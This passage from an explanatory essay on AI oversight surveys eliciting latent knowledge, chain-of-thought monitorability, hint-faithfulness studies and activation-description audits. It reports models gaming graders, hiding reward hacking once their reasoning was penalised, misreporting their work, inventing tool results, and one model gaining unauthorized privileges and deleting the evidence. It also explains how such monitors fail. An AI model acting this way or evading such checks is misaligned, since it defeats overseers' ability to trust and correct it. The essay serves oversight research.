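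An overseer can recognize several other bad reasons without understanding the subject, such as guessing or copying an answer. Mistakes in the technical reasoning are as hard to spot as before, so faithful explanations can expose only some of the errors. Suppose 100 of a system's 1,000 answers are wrong, and it reached 50 of the wrong answers and 45 of the right ones by guessing or flattery. An overseer with perfectly faithful explanations could reject those 95 answers. Of the remaining 905, 50 would still be wrong, or about 5.5 percent instead of 10.

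Fok and Weld accept that, beyond individual decisions, faithful explanations can help people learn what a system can do, find its faults and predict how it will behave in new situations. Much of an overseer's work consists of tasks like these.

### The vault and the camera

A system may also have information that would settle the question but leave it out of its answer. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates this with an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. A model predicts what the camera will show next, given the video so far and a possible sequence of actions. The system then searches for actions whose predicted video people would like.

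People can follow some of these plans, but others are too complicated. One plan might let a thief take the diamond and make the camera show a picture of it still in place, so the predicted video would look perfect. More cameras would help, but a sufficiently capable system might find a plan that fools them all. Christiano and colleagues also think it would be dangerous to rely on adding ever more sensors to protect the diamond from the system that guards it.

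To predict what a hacked camera will show, the prediction model must somehow represent the hacking in its calculations. In that sense, it "knows" that the diamond is gone. The owner doesn't know this, but the fact is easy to understand, so one honest answer could tell them. They could then reject the plan without understanding how the theft would have worked.

The obvious approach is to add a part to the model, called a reporter, that answers questions about what is happening. Developers would train it on simple situations in which people are sure of the truth, and hope that it stays honest in complicated ones. But two very different reporters would do equally well in this training:

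- A direct translator converts the prediction model's own account of events into terms that people use.
- A human simulator works out what a person would believe after watching the video, and reports that.

The direct translator and the human simulator give the same answers whenever people are right about what happened, so the training data can't distinguish them. If the diamond has been stolen but a hacked camera shows it in place, the direct translator reports that it is gone and the human simulator reports that it is there. Mistakes in the training data favor the human simulator, because it earns reward for repeating them while the direct translator loses reward for answering correctly.

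Direct translation may also be difficult in itself. The prediction model might record what is at each point in space, whereas a person thinks of the diamond as being "in the vault" or "in the thief's bag". Converting between these two descriptions is simple, but a more capable system may use concepts that people don't have. The Alignment Research Center's announcement of the work, *ARC's first technical report*, describes the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI system's model of the world and a person's.

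The Alignment Research Center later ran a contest for solutions, and its *ELK prize results* describes one strategy that uses pairs of situations in which the video is identical but the diamond is safe in only one. A human simulator gives the same answers in both, so developers could reward reporters whose answers differ. But a reporter could also earn this reward by reacting to an irrelevant difference between the situations, so different answers don't prove that it is honest.

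*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes training a model under oversight of varying quality, telling it how good the oversight is, and then asking it to act as if an ideal evaluator were watching. This also depends on the model generalizing from imperfect evaluators to an ideal one that was absent from training.

### Reading the written reasoning

Overseers can read the reasoning traces that many models write before answering. Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, tested five models on expert-level exam questions, competition mathematics and abstract puzzles. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro score each trace from 0 to 4 for legibility and coverage. Legibility here means only that a person can follow the text, so it is narrower than the legibility of a solution in the prover-verifier game. Coverage means that the text contains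 all the reasoning a person with the user's expertise would need to reach the same answer.

To test the scoring, they damaged good traces by encoding the text or removing important steps, and the scores fell as expected. On undamaged traces, the five models' average scores ranged from 97.3 to 99.9 percent of the maximum for legibility and from 95.3 to 99.4 percent for coverage.

These scores are encouraging, but they describe only the text, not what caused the answer. Emmons and colleagues say they can't measure faithfulness directly, because nobody can fully interpret a model's internal computation as reasoning. They chose hard problems because a model is more likely to need its written steps to solve them. On an easy problem, the text may only justify an answer the model would have given anyway.

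They also scored only traces that led to correct answers, to avoid confusing unclear writing with a lack of ability. An overseer is more interested in traces that led to wrong answers. The AI scorer may also have filled in missing steps itself. GPT-OSS-120B scored 96.7 percent for coverage, although Roytburg and colleagues had found its traces among the least helpful to weaker models.

Researchers can test faithfulness more directly by planting a cause. They add a misleading hint to a question and look at cases in which it changed the model's answer. They then check whether the model mentions the hint. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports 10,506 such cases from models whose full reasoning was available:

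| | Final answer mentions the hint | Final answer omits it |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning mentions the hint | 32.4% | 55.4% |
| Reasoning omits it | 0.5% | 11.8% |

Someone who read only the final answers would have seen the hint mentioned in about a third of the cases, compared with about 88 percent for someone who read the reasoning. This is a strong argument for giving overseers the full reasoning, which some developers show to users only as a summary. But the study detected mentions partly by searching for keywords, and reasoning can mention a hint without disclosing that it decided the answer. For example, the reasoning could include a rejection of the hint even though the final answer was still based on it.

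*Lie to Me* (2026) found that model families differed widely in how often they acknowledged hints. In every family, models acknowledged hints that applied social pressure less often than hints that involved breaking rules. If the pattern holds outside these tests, written reasoning may be especially poor at revealing flattery.

The high coverage scores are compatible with the omitted hints because a model may have to write out a long calculation to get it right, but following a hint takes almost no work. Written reasoning is therefore more likely to reveal a complicated plan than a simple bias.

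The post *why do models task game*, which mainly studies DeepSeek v4 Pro, describes models that misrepresented the work they had done. Their reasoning often contained no plan to deceive, only an ordinary line such as "Let me summarize what I've done." The post leaves open whether this reflects an intention to deceive or a habit that happens to produce false reports. Either way, an overseer who searched such reasoning for signs of deception would have found none.

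### A penalty on the reasoning

A developer who finds bad reasoning might want to penalize it in training. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google did this by accident, when a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61 percent, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

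According to details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), the 61 percent drop was in how often words related to reward hacking appeared. Features of the solutions associated with reward hacking became 26 percent more common. Someone who monitored the model by counting suspicious words would have concluded that cheating had fallen by more than half, when it had probably increased.

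If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26 percent, then for every 100 at the start there were 126 at the end. The number left unmentioned in the reasoning would have risen from about 11 to 46, while the number mentioned would have fallen only from about 89 to 80. Most shortcuts would still have been mentioned, but an overseer would have missed about four times as many as before.

Google also examined a comparable run in which the model's reasoning was not exposed to the penalty. In that run, the model mentioned hacking about as often at the end as at the beginning, which suggests that the penalty caused the change. The affected run was small and not part of any production model, so the exact figures may not apply elsewhere. Still, the direction of the change is what one would expect, because a model can avoid the penalty either by not cheating or by not writing about it. Google cites the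 case as an example of why it doesn't penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

Written reasoning may become less informative even without such a penalty. Cheng notes that an earlier Google model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was unusually good at controlling its written reasoning, which could make it easier to leave things out. Nobody knew this at its release because the test for it didn't exist yet. Developers may also build models that do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) relays reports that OpenAI's Astra model would use "recurrent depth", a technique that lets a model work outside the usual sequence of reasoning steps.

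### Examining the model's internal activity

Checkers can also look at a model's activations, the numbers its network computes as it processes text. These can contain information that never appears in the model's writing. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) studies a method for turning activations into English.

The method trains two models together. The first receives an activation, *h*, and writes a description of it. The second receives only the description and reconstructs the original numbers from it. Training reduces the squared difference between *h* and the reconstruction, so the description has to carry information about the activation. Nobody has to judge whether the description is true, so training doesn't directly reward descriptions for being believable.

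Anthropic has used these descriptions to audit its models before release. Bazzani and Mossing report that during the training of Claude Opus 4.8, the descriptions revealed cases in which the model seemed to be reasoning about a grader, although neither the prompt nor the output mentioned grading. In another case, an early version of Claude Mythos Preview found a way to gain unauthorized privileges on a computer and then removed the evidence. According to the descriptions, it removed the evidence to avoid detection.

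Bazzani and Mossing also tested whether the method could reveal information that a model fails to report when asked. They gave a small model, Qwen3-8B, either a text or only descriptions of its activations on that text, and asked it to identify the writer's age, period or native language. They tried 32 wordings of the questions, and the model did better with the descriptions for almost all of them.

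This is a small version of what the owner of the vault needs. But the correct answers were known, and the much more capable Claude Opus 4.8 could often identify the attributes from the text alone. Overseers of the strongest model have no more capable model to help them. Qwen also wasn't trained to hide an author's age, so the result doesn't show that the method would work on a model trained to conceal something.

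One objection is that the describing model may just paraphrase the text the other model is reading. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) describes early training that uses summaries of the preceding text, which initially inclines the describing model to paraphrase. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) answers this objection in one setting, using three copies of a model, each trained to keep a different word secret. All three read the same text, but the descriptions of their activations gave three different answers, which paraphrasing can't explain.

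*Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) extends this by describing how a retrained model's activations differ from the original's. The method recovered the secret word for most of the models tested. On the harder task of detecting a model that retraining had made broadly misaligned, it beat a method without access to the model's internals, but not the best existing methods for comparing models.

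### Checking the descriptions

A description can identify an activation without explaining it, as a shelf number identifies a library book without indicating its subject. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites work by Chalnev in which descriptions identified the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7 percent of the time. Chalnev took this mostly as confirmation that the two models could pass information to each other, not that the descriptions were good. Simpler tools were better at classifying the same activations.

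Longer training can make descriptions less useful. In Bazzani and Mossing's tests, every measure improved during the first 100 rounds. After that, the reconstructions kept improving, but the descriptions became worse at revealing a book's period or the method behind a mathematical answer. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that training may replace information an auditor wants with information that is more useful for reconstructing the numbers. A description could also score well by repeating the original text word for word.

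The descriptions also often contain false claims. Bazzani and Mossing reduced these by adding a short final training stage in which an AI judge rewarded claims it could verify and penalized those it could disprove. When they used this reward throughout training, the descriptions became vague and hesitant. The judge could check only claims about the text, such as whether a passage mentioned a contract, and not the kind an auditor most needs to check, such as whether the model regarded the contract as a forgery.

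The descriptions did not reliably show why a model gave an answer, either. Bazzani and Mossing tested whether the descriptions could be used to distinguish wrong answers caused by a misleading hint from ordinary mistakes. Neither their improvements to the method nor training beyond the first 100 rounds helped. In a study they cite by Karvonen and colleagues, several ways of reading activations, including this one, were no better than reading the transcript at predicting whether changing the prompt would change the model's behavior. The activations may contain little information about what the model would have done given a different prompt, in which case a better description wouldn't help.

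The reading tool can also be faulty. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) examines how further training can leave a related tool unable to detect particular concepts. That tool is a model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. If it reports nothing suspicious, the audited model may be hiding nothing, or the tool may be missing what is hidden. Auditors can test for this on models with known secrets, but a tool that finds a secret word may still miss a motive nobody planted.

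For now, descriptions of activations are most useful when they point to something people can check in another way. In one of Bazzani and Mossing's tests, Qwen couldn't complete clerical tasks because a tool was broken, and in some cases it invented the results without saying so. Some descriptions of its activations contained phrases such as "mock license records". An auditor who saw that phrase could look for the real records instead of having to trust the description. If a description attributed a policy recommendation to flattery, the auditor would have a reason for suspicion but no comparable record to check.
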